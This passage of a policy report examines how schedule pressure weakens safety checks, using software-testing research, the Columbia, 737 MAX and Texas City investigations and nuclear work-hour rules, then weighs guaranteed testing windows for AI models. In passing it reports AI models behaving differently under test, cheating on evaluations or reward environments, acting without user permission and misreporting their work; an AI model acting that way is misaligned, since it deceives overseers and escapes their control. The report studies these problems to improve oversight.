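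In other studies that Mäntylä and Itkonen review, people also missed more when they went faster. In one, programmers who reviewed fewer than 200 lines of code an hour caught between 56% and 66% of the defects, while those who reviewed more than 800 caught about half as many. In an experiment with 179 professional auditors, time pressure made them more efficient but less effective. However, students writing database queries did no worse under pressure, though their tasks took 21 minutes at most. Research on whole software projects suggests that mild pressure improves performance, while heavy pressure causes mistakes and makes people less committed to the schedule.

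Mäntylä, Petersen and Pfahl, in *How many individuals to use in a QA task*, worked out mathematically how to divide a fixed amount of testing time. The best number of people depended on how hard each defect was to find and on the total time available. A hundred people with two hours each could not reach a flaw that takes one person 30 hours of continuous work, unless they could build on one another's work.

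### Which effects apply to AI testing

The studies measure three effects of haste or fatigue, some of which are more likely than others to apply to AI testing.

| Effect | Where researchers found it | What has to be true for it to apply to AI testing |
|---|---|---|
| Less time means that people find fewer problems | Software testing, code review, auditing | The flaws are ones that a longer search could reveal |
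| Less time makes people readier to approve | Drug regulation, patents | Release is what happens unless someone finds a reason to stop it |
| Overloaded people make more mistakes | Intensive care | The amount of work stays the same when staff or hours are cut |

The effect on detection probably applies to manual work such as attacking safeguards and reading transcripts, but its size may differ. Unlike some AI models, a text editor doesn't behave differently when it is being tested, and the students could usually recognize a defect when they saw one. Their results are weak evidence about automated tests, which are often limited by computing power.

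The effect on approval has the best evidence, because it appears in two unrelated kinds of institution and in very large datasets. Applying it to AI also requires the fewest assumptions about the technology, since people deciding whether to launch a model face much the same incentives as those deciding whether to approve a drug. Nobody knows how large the effect might be at an AI company. Researchers can't easily copy the bunching design there, because every model comes out on its launch date and there is no group approved at other times to compare. They could instead check whether more problems were found after launches where managers had less time between the final results and the release. Companies have published those dates for only a few models.

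The medical evidence is the hardest to apply. A doctor's mistake can harm a patient within minutes, while a tester can repeat a run the next day if there is still time before the launch. The trials also don't indicate how many more errors a tester would make after a 70-hour week. The finding about load does seem to apply, because test teams also have a fixed list of tasks and a limited number of people.

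## What accident investigations say about schedule pressure

Accident investigators can read emails and interview staff, so they can sometimes trace a skipped or weakened check to a deadline set by senior managers. Statistical studies can show how often hurried decisions go wrong, but they reveal little about what happens inside an organisation as a deadline approaches. Investigators cautiously linked the loss of the space shuttle Columbia to a particular deadline. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes and the Texas City refinery explosion, they found pressure or exhaustion, but no single deadline that caused it.

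### The space station date and the loss of Columbia

On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank 82 seconds after lift-off and hit the left wing. The shuttle broke up as it returned to Earth 16 days later, killing all seven astronauts. The board that investigated the accident looked closely at NASA's planned launch date of 19 February 2004 for Node 2, a section of the International Space Station.

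The International Space Station was late and over budget, and NASA had to persuade the White House and Congress that it could keep to a schedule. The deadline was realistic when managers approved it in 2001. Repairs and delays then used up the spare time, but NASA did not move the deadline. By late 2002, meeting it required ten launches in less than 16 months.

NASA constantly reminded staff of the launch date. The head of NASA got monthly briefings on how many spare days were left, and headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the launch. To gain time, managers had teams work through holidays, reduced some tests and ran tasks in parallel. Seven flight controllers on Columbia's mission lacked current certification, and five of them were due to work on the next mission.

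Harold Gehman, who chaired the board that investigated the Columbia accident, said that every manager denied there was schedule pressure, while every worker reported a lot of it (quoted in Cowing 2003, *NASA Responds to the Columbia Accident Report*). The board thought the evidence supported the workers.

If NASA classified a fault as an "in-flight anomaly", it had to fix the fault or prove it harmless before the next launch. NASA had given this label to every earlier loss of foam it had noticed from the same part of the tank. In October 2002, foam from there hit a booster rocket during a launch of the shuttle Atlantis, and the engineers who reviewed the film recommended the same label. Managers instead gave the tank team an "action" to find the cause by 5 December, although the next launch was planned for 10 November. The deadline later slipped to after Columbia's return, so NASA flew two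 missions with the problem unresolved.

At the review before the first of those missions, the tank's project manager argued that foam had never endangered a shuttle and that the design of that part had not changed. The second claim was wrong. NASA's safety office put the chance of another loss at 1%, while the accident board later estimated about 10%. Over two flights, the chance of at least one loss would be 2% by the first estimate and 19% by the second. Linda Ham, who led the team managing Columbia's flight, had attended the review and called its reasoning "lousy" in an email she wrote while the shuttle was in orbit.

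Engineers and managers asked three times for pictures of Columbia's wing in orbit, but the shuttle programme's leaders declined to get them. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, the leaders worried more about how the foam strike would affect the schedule than about the danger to the shuttle. In 1988, by contrast, NASA told the crew of Atlantis on the second day of the flight to use a camera to inspect damage from a debris strike.

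The board concluded that the commitment to the Node 2 date had influenced many decisions and may have subtly influenced how managers handled both foam strikes. It was more definite about management practices in general, which it called "as much a cause of the accident as the foam" (quoted by Spaceflight Now).

That caution seems right, because NASA had been getting used to foam damage since the first shuttle flight in 1981. In 1992 it launched a mission without resolving a foam anomaly from the previous flight. The first mission after the October strike also had to bring home a station crew close to its 180-day limit. The Node 2 date probably made it easier to set aside a check that was already weak.

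Before the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986, engineers at the company that built its booster rockets advised against launching in cold weather because rubber seals might fail. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, later testified that they had been expected to prove the launch unsafe, when the usual rule was to prove it safe. Under that rule, unfinished work counts in favour of launching, just as unfinished work in patent examination counts in favour of granting the patent. Columbia's engineers were in much the same position, because they needed evidence of damage to get the pictures that could have provided it.

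NASA's reviewers were also reassured by the claim that another foam loss was no more likely than on earlier flights. Anthropic reasoned similarly when it based its rating of Opus 5's alignment risk partly on its rating for Fable 5. Such a comparison can be no more reliable than the evidence about the earlier flight or model.

### Boeing employees who certified Boeing's aircraft

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor caused software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Transportation Committee, attributes the crashes to faulty technical assumptions, a lack of transparency at Boeing and weak oversight by the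 Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* reports that the committee criticised Boeing for rushing the programme to compete with Airbus. Testers of AI models also describe time pressure from competition.

Schedule pressure could affect safety checks because the FAA lets some Boeing employees decide on its behalf whether a design meets its rules. AirInsight quotes the committee's conclusion that the FAA's oversight structure "creates inherent conflicts of interest". The committee found several cases in which these employees had not told the FAA something important. Some had raised a concern inside Boeing, but it went no further.

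DeFazio and Larsen, who led the congressional investigation, cite an internal Boeing survey from November 2016, four months before the FAA certified the MAX. Of the employees who responded, 39% perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. Official complaints would therefore probably have understated the problem. But the survey measured only what people felt, so we can't tell from it whether anyone approved a design they would otherwise have rejected.

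After the crashes, the FAA sent Boeing letters of investigation in June 2019 and March 2020 about possible undue pressure on employees who acted on the FAA's behalf, according to a government inspector general's report cited by Claims Journal (2020). Such a letter opens an inquiry and does not establish wrongdoing. Lawmakers on the committee wrote that problems with the delegation system "played key contributing roles" in both crashes.

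The evidence that haste in the factory contributed is much weaker. In June 2018, while Boeing was raising production from 47 to 52 aircraft a month, a manager named Edward Pierson warned the head of the 737 programme that workers were exhausted and were bypassing established procedures. With 38 unfinished aircraft parked outside, he recommended pausing the production line. It took him more than five weeks to get a meeting, and Boeing kept increasing production.

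Boeing built both aircraft that crashed soon after that warning. But Pierson had no part in designing the MAX, and the committee traced the crashes mainly to its design. On the Indonesian aircraft, the faulty sensor was a refurbished replacement that an airline mechanic had fitted the day before the crash. Pierson's emails are good evidence of how a tight schedule affected the workforce, but they don't establish that the schedule caused either crash.

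AI developers that test their own models have a similar conflict of interest. Their testers judge a product that their employer wants to sell, and outsiders mostly learn only what the company chooses to tell them. Two OpenAI employees warned executives about poor monitoring, and the public found out only because a newspaper obtained their emails. Most testers at AI companies answer only to the company, whereas Boeing's delegated employees acted for a regulator that could investigate pressure on them.

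Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the 737 MAX's certification had complied with the rules. If so, an aircraft with a fatal flaw passed the required checks, much as the flattering version of GPT-4o passed OpenAI's. A later certification date would have helped only if someone had used the extra time to question the assumptions behind those checks.

### Twenty-nine days of 12-hour shifts

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured 180, according to *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Concludes "Organizational and Safety Deficiencies at All Levels"* (2007), from the CSB, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents. Operators were restarting a unit after a maintenance shutdown, and by that morning they had worked 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row.

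Operators at BP Texas City overfilled a distillation tower because an outlet valve stayed closed for more than three hours, contrary to the start-up procedure. EHS Today's *CSB* reports that investigators used a method from transport accident investigations to conclude that the operators were probably tired. TapRooT's *Was Fatigue a Root Cause of BP Texas City Explosion?* quotes an investigator's explanation that fatigue can make people fixate on one reading and ignore others. The operators were watching a gauge that wrongly showed the liquid level falling.

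Rested operators could have made the same mistake. Someone had calibrated the gauge incorrectly, dirt had made a backup gauge unreadable, and an alarm failed to sound. The unit also had too few operators and supervisors for a start-up. Fatigue was one likely cause among many, and the evidence doesn't show how much difference a week off would have made.

The CSB found that cost-cutting and production pressures had harmed safety at the refinery, though it did not trace the long shifts to a fixed date like the Node 2 launch. It also found that no federal safety rule or industry guideline addressed fatigue as a risk (CSB, *Status Change Summary*), and it recommended that the oil industry write a fatigue standard.

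### Working-hour limits at US nuclear plants

The nuclear industry already had limits on working hours. In 1982 its regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), told plants that staff should not work more than 16 hours in a day, 24 in two days or 72 in a week, according to the NRC's *Nuclear Power Plant Staff Working Hours*. The NRC replaced this policy with a binding rule in 2008. eCFR's *§ 26.205 Work hours* gives the version of the rule in force in July 2026.

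| Period | Limit |
|---|---|
| Any 24 hours | 16 hours of work |
| Any 48 hours | 26 hours of work |
| Any 7 days | 72 hours of work |
| Between shifts | A 10-hour break, or 8 hours when a crew is changing schedules |
| Any 9 days | At least one 34-hour break |
| Average over up to 6 weeks | 54 hours of work a week, or a minimum number of days off |

The minimum number of days off depends on the job and the length of the shift. An operator on 12-hour shifts must average two and a half days off a week, which also works out to 54 hours of work. The industry had asked for a 54-hour average calculated over a whole quarter (Federal Register, 2011). The NRC's shorter averaging period makes it harder to offset many heavy weeks with later light ones.

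The Texas City operators worked 84 hours a week, so their schedule would have broken both the 72-hour limit and the rule on 34-hour breaks. The weeks of more than 90 hours that some OpenAI and Anthropic employees have described would also break the 72-hour limit.

The rule is looser when a plant shuts down a reactor for refuelling or repairs. For the first 60 days, operators working on the shutdown need only three days off in every 15, and maintenance workers one in every seven. The daily and weekly limits on work hours and the minimum breaks still apply. An operator on 12-hour shifts could therefore work 144 hours in 15 days, or about 67 a week.

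A plant can also waive the limits for one worker, but only to deal with a threat to safety or to keep the site secure, according to NRC's *10 CFR 26, Final Rule, Reg Analysis, Appendix 3*. It can't waive them just because work is behind schedule. A supervisor must assess the worker within the four hours before the extra work begins, according to NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Managing Fatigue*. The limits don't apply during a declared plant emergency, and the NRC offered plants temporary exemptions during the COVID-19 pandemic if they managed fatigue in other ways.

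In June 2026 the NRC proposed another exception, for events that force staff to stay on site. Plants could then use alternative fatigue controls for up to 60 days, according to the law firm Pillsbury. NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) would also end plants' annual fatigue reports to the regulator, though the ordinary limits would stay.

The rule covers workload as well as hours. Each year, plants must review the hours people worked and the waivers granted to judge whether they have enough staff. This review should make it harder to repeat the apparent mistake of the hospitals in the intensive care trial.

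The limits cover operators, maintenance workers and security guards, whose mistakes can have immediate effects, but not most engineers. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Protecting Against Fatigued Nuclear Plant Workers* explains that a second engineer has to check an engineer's calculations and a third person has to approve them. AI testers are more like the engineers, because a colleague can catch a misread transcript before the model is released. But a short-staffed test team may not have anyone free to do that second check.

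### How far the comparison with AI holds

Investigators study projects that failed, so their reports can't show how often projects succeed under the same pressure. NASA was working towards the same deadline when it flew the two shuttle missions before Columbia's last, and both landed safely. If 80% of large projects were under heavy schedule pressure and the pressure had no effect on safety, four accidents chosen at random would still all involve it 41% of the time.

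Investigators also know the outcome, which can make a warning look clearer than it was. The Columbia board's 10% estimate came from seven foam losses on 72 flights with good enough images. One of the seven was the accident itself, and NASA had overlooked two others until the board asked it to search its old images. In late 2002, managers knew of four losses on the 71 earlier flights with good enough images, or about 6%. The safety office's 1% estimate was still much too low, but by less than the board's figure suggests.

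Accident reports are better evidence of how deadlines cause harm than of how often they do, which they are poor evidence for. In the Columbia case, managers kept the review but changed which faults could stop a launch. Emails and meeting records from the time support that account, so it doesn't depend only on later recollections.

These industries also knew much more than AI developers do about what could go wrong and how to check for it. NASA's original design required that the fuel tank shed no debris, and BP had a written start-up procedure, so investigators could identify when someone departed from the standard. AI companies have their own thresholds and procedures, but testers don't agree on how much elicitation is enough or what can be concluded from a test that finds no problems. For example, METR had trouble scoring GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating.

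Time pressure is in some respects less of a concern for AI companies than it was for NASA. If no existing test can reveal a flaw, spending less time on those tests doesn't make the flaw more likely to be missed. A company can also withdraw a model after release, as OpenAI did with its GPT-4o update, whereas NASA could not undo a launch. Withdrawing a model helps only if the company can see the harm and the harm is slow enough to stop.

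On balance, though, the lack of accepted tests probably makes time pressure a greater concern. Testers who can't apply a standard have to design new tests, investigate odd results and argue about what they mean, and this work tends to get cut when a model is late or the launch date is fixed. Managers also have more room to interpret a doubtful result to suit the schedule. NASA had a rule for foam losses and 20 years of flights to learn from, and its managers still found a way around the rule. An AI company that shortens a test may not be breaking any agreed standard, so even thorough investigators might be unable to show after an accident that the deadline had weakened the test.

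## Whether guaranteed testing time would help

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives 20 business days as an example of a suitable testing period. That one sentence is the nearest thing to an agreed standard, and most outside evaluators have had less time. A guaranteed 20 days would probably help them find flaws that take a week or two of searching, but it would do little for a team that is short of staff or keeps getting new versions of the model.

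### Twenty business days in the European Code

Appendix 3.4 of the Code's safety chapter requires companies to give test teams enough time to design or adapt their tests, fix them, run them and analyse the results. The time needed depends on the risk and on how new the test method is. Under the text reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, "at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks" and test methods. Systemic risks are large-scale dangers from the most capable models, including biological attacks, cyberattacks and loss of human control.

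The appendix introduces the 20-day figure with "For example", so it is a guide and not a strict minimum. The appendix doesn't explain where the figure comes from. The 20 days also include designing the tests, which evaluators can partly do before they have access to the model. A company that gave an evaluator ten days to prepare and ten days of access could argue that it had followed the guidance.

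Apollo had three days with GPT-6 Astra, or 15% of the 20 days, and METR had ten days with Opus 5.5, or 50%. A low percentage doesn't prove that a company broke the Code, because preparation also counts toward the 20 days.

Under the same appendix, testers should have a relevant doctorate, three years' experience or something comparable. The company must provide enough computing power to repeat runs, and engineers to fix bugs that make a model look weaker than it is. It must also provide "adequate staffing", but the appendix sets no number. A company that uses external evaluators may accept their assurance that they have enough people. An evaluator that depends on the company's goodwill for access has a reason to give that assurance too readily.

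Signing the Code is voluntary. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a tool for complying with the EU's AI Act. The Act binds every company that offers a sufficiently advanced model in the EU, and those that don't sign the Code must show compliance another way. The safety chapter's drafters assumed its rules would apply to five to 15 companies. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the Code and xAI has signed the safety chapter, according to the Commission's page as quoted by AI for Less Suffering. Anthropic has also signed the Code, while Meta refused in 2025.

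Under the Act's original timetable, the Commission has been able to fine these companies since August 2026, by up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act doesn't specify how many days testing must last, so a company that allowed ten days could argue that ten were enough. The Commission's AI Office would need its own experts to dispute that. The drafters wanted the office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff.

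A company can also skip external evaluation if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the full process. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the older one on quick benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially raise the risk, and have no known differences that would raise the risk. A second exception applies if the company can't find qualified evaluators despite an early search, such as a public call lasting 20 business days. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This second exception could undermine longer testing windows, because evaluators who spend four weeks on each model have less time for others, and more companies could truthfully report that they couldn't find qualified evaluators.

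AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, includes a similar but narrower statement. As miclchen quotes it, at least 20 business days are "often necessary" to assess "substantially novel systems", which would not include a small update to an existing model.

### What US law and federal policy require

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which the states' governors signed in 2025, rely mainly on disclosure. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new model, to report on their risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. Neither law sets a minimum number of days for testing. Readers may therefore learn that a company used an outside evaluator but not how long the evaluator had to test the model.

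President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (The White House, 2026), gives only a maximum number of days. It directs agencies to design a voluntary framework under which companies could give the government access to models with advanced cyber abilities for up to 30 days before releasing them to other "trusted partners". Thirty calendar days contain 20 to 22 weekdays, so a company that offered the whole period would match the European figure, but three days would also be within the limit. An earlier draft had allowed up to 90 days, according to a Politico report cited by SiliconANGLE (2026).

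The order also sets no deadlines for the government to respond, according to the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026), so a company could hand over a model without knowing when it would hear back. The government has since settled the details, and the tests cover only cybersecurity, according to The Next Web's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*. The administration planned to keep the final version confidential (Axios, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026), so outsiders may not be able to check whether it includes a minimum testing time.

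Before the framework existed, the government delayed one launch through a request. In June 2026, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. A source told Axios that officials stepped in because the model's abilities resembled those of Anthropic's Mythos (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). OpenAI agreed and began a limited preview on 26 June. The White House cleared the model after technical testing, and the general release followed on 9 July (Holmberg, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, 2026).

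The limited preview lasted 13 days. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI planned to use about two weeks before the full launch for more attacks on the model by human testers. Sam Altman later said that the company had made many changes during its talks with officials (Fortune, 2026). The delay probably led to some useful work, though it isn't clear how many of the changes came from testing. The preview also let a few customers use the model while testing continued, which a rule requiring a set number of testing days before release would not normally allow.

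None of this guaranteed testing time, because the government had published no criteria or timetable. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, called the result an "informal" licensing regime "with no consistent rules". With a fixed minimum testing time, companies would at least know in advance how long they had to wait.

### Objections to a fixed minimum

The model may change while evaluators are testing it. Suppose a company hands over a checkpoint 20 working days before launch, then replaces it at the end of day 10 and again at the end of day 15. The evaluators would have 20 days of access but only five with the version that users will get.

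A rule could instead start the testing period when the company delivers a stable checkpoint, meaning one that it does not plan to train further. The company could then no longer count days that evaluators spent on abandoned versions. But if the evaluators found a serious flaw on day 18, fixing it would change the model, and restarting the whole testing period would give the company a reason to leave the flaw unfixed. A more practical rule would require a few extra days on the repaired model, so that evaluators could repeat the tests that the fix might affect.

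Extra days also help little if nobody is free to work on them. In the earlier example, four testers with ten days have a 92% chance of finding a flaw that takes 100 hours on average to find. If they get 20 days but must split into pairs to test two models at once, their chance rises only to 94%. A second model is quite likely to arrive in that time, because 20 business days are 28 calendar days and Anthropic alone released a model every 24 days on average between April and September 2026.

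The Code addresses part of this problem by requiring access, computing and staff as well as time. Charnock and colleagues also treat time as only one part of an evaluator's access, along with the model's workings and information about how the company built and tested it. A company that gave evaluators four weeks but withheld the version of the model without refusals would be following the least useful part of the guidance.

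If a rule requires 20 days of testing, evaluators can also end up running their usual tests for 20 days just to comply. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that when its staff began limited internal use of a model built for long tasks, they found failures that its pre-release tests had missed. The company paused access, built new tests from those failures and then restored limited access. It concluded that no fixed set of tests can predict everything a model will do (*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, 2026).

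Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about the models involved in its cybersecurity incidents, admitting that its pre-release audits "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests, including a deliberately misconfigured hacking exercise that the model can't solve within the rules. Both companies learned what to test for from events outside their normal release tests, and they probably would not have learned it by running the old tests for longer.

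A guaranteed minimum testing time isn't enough on its own, but it could still help. An evaluator can sometimes build and check a new test in 20 days, but can hardly do so in three. A regulator could also ask evaluators to report which flaws they would probably have missed, so that a company couldn't present 20 days of routine runs as proof of safety.

Rivals also may not wait while a company tests its models. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, argued during the GPT-5.6 dispute that the US departs from its strategy of winning the AI race "at our peril" (Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, 2026). Anthropic had made a similar point about competition in February, when it dropped a commitment to pause training if its models outgrew its ability to control them (Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

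A rule that applied to every company would remove most of this disadvantage. The EU's rules come fairly close, since they cover foreign companies too, but a company could still release a model elsewhere first. The delay may also do less harm than it seems. If every launch moved back two weeks and the company kept developing its next model in the meantime, it would release models just as often as before. Customers would still get each model two weeks later, which matters most when a rival is about to launch.

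### Alternatives to a fixed number of days

Evaluators could get more time when a model is much more capable than the last one. Charnock and colleagues suggest a similar approach to access, in which basic access might be enough for a minor update, while a "step-change" in abilities might call for comprehensive information and access to the model's internal workings. A regulator could, for example, require five days of testing for a small update and 20 or more for a large advance.

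Basing testing time on the size of the advance would direct scarce evaluators to the models that need them most. But the company would first have to measure the advance, and it has an interest in finding a small one. Abilities are also a poor guide to behaviour. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, about a month after GPT-6 Astra. According to Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, for The Wall Street Journal, the new model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but it was less honest about what it had done and more likely to go ahead without the user's permission. A rule based on the version number, or on a modest gain in test scores, might have given evaluators little time to test a model that behaved worse than the one before.

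OpenAI cancelled that release after its own researchers raised concerns during internal testing. Nobody outside the company had guaranteed them any testing time. They needed enough time to find the problem and leaders willing to act on it, and they had both. OpenAI's leaders could also have gone ahead with the release. According to Future of Life Institute (2025), in November 2025 the company's Safety Advisory Group could only make recommendations, which the leadership could accept or reject under the oversight of a board committee.

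Giving someone outside the product side of the company the power to stop a launch would help when managers go ahead despite a warning, as they did with the flattering version of GPT-4o. Fazl Barez, who leads an AI governance programme at Oxford, welcomed OpenAI's cancellation of the rollout but said such choices should not depend solely on a company's voluntary process (Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*). The power to stop a launch would not replace testing time, because whoever holds it can act only on what the testers have found.

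The rule could also change what happens when the evidence is unclear. At OpenAI, staff are now supposed to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alarm from internal monitoring is false. A similar rule for launches would postpone the release if tests were unfinished. Managers would then have a reason to give testers enough time, because a late report would delay the launch.

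Limits on workload would deal more directly with tired or overstretched staff. Nuclear plants limit working hours, but capping only the hours of AI testers could repeat the mistake of the intensive care trial, in which better-rested doctors apparently had too many patients. A better rule might limit how many models each person tests at once, but companies and evaluators would then have to hire more people or test fewer models, and qualified testers are already hard to find.

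### Slower development since August 2026

Companies could also give safety staff more time by training and releasing models more slowly. OpenAI and Anthropic both did some of this in 2026, mostly in response to security incidents.

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. It was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it used smaller runs to check the models' behaviour. Much of its work with Astra remained on hold until staff could move it to more secure systems. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's safety policy had already committed it to pausing development of a model that reached the "critical" cyber threshold.

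Anthropic at first said its safeguards made such a pause unnecessary (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). But on 31 August, it disclosed that it had paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. It had also stopped outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, and briefly stopped its own, while it made the test environments safer. The slowdown therefore reduced testing for a time, although later tests should have been safer to run.

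The same disclosure contains some of the best evidence that stopping work can uncover problems. By the spring, Anthropic was producing training environments (the tasks and scoring rules a model learns from) faster than its staff could check them. In April it froze all changes to them for about a month. During the freeze, staff flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could win by cheating, and put these back into use only after fixing them. Anthropic doesn't report how many they would have found without the freeze, and some faulty environments still got through, but the month gave staff time to catch up on problems.

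Pausing part of their training to improve security did not necessarily lead these companies to give evaluators more time before release. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, 16 days after it announced its training pause, and Apollo still had only three days to test it. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 the day after it disclosed its own pauses, and Mythos 5.2 about ten weeks later.

In September, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei joined others in calling for a slower pace across the industry (The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies shared safety standards, and he wanted the companies' own safety policies to become mandatory (Kahn). Anthropic supports a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing".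 Neither company has tied its support to a minimum testing window.

Ajeya Cotra of METR, writing in a personal capacity, thinks companies should keep slowing down on their own when safety requires it. But in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra doubts that anyone knows enough yet to set good shared standards, because companies publish too little about the risks and how well their precautions work. The same lack of published evidence makes the 20-day figure hard to assess. If evaluators published the day they found each serious flaw, how many people were searching, and which version they were testing, regulators could begin to estimate how many flaws a 20-day window would catch that a 10-day window misses.
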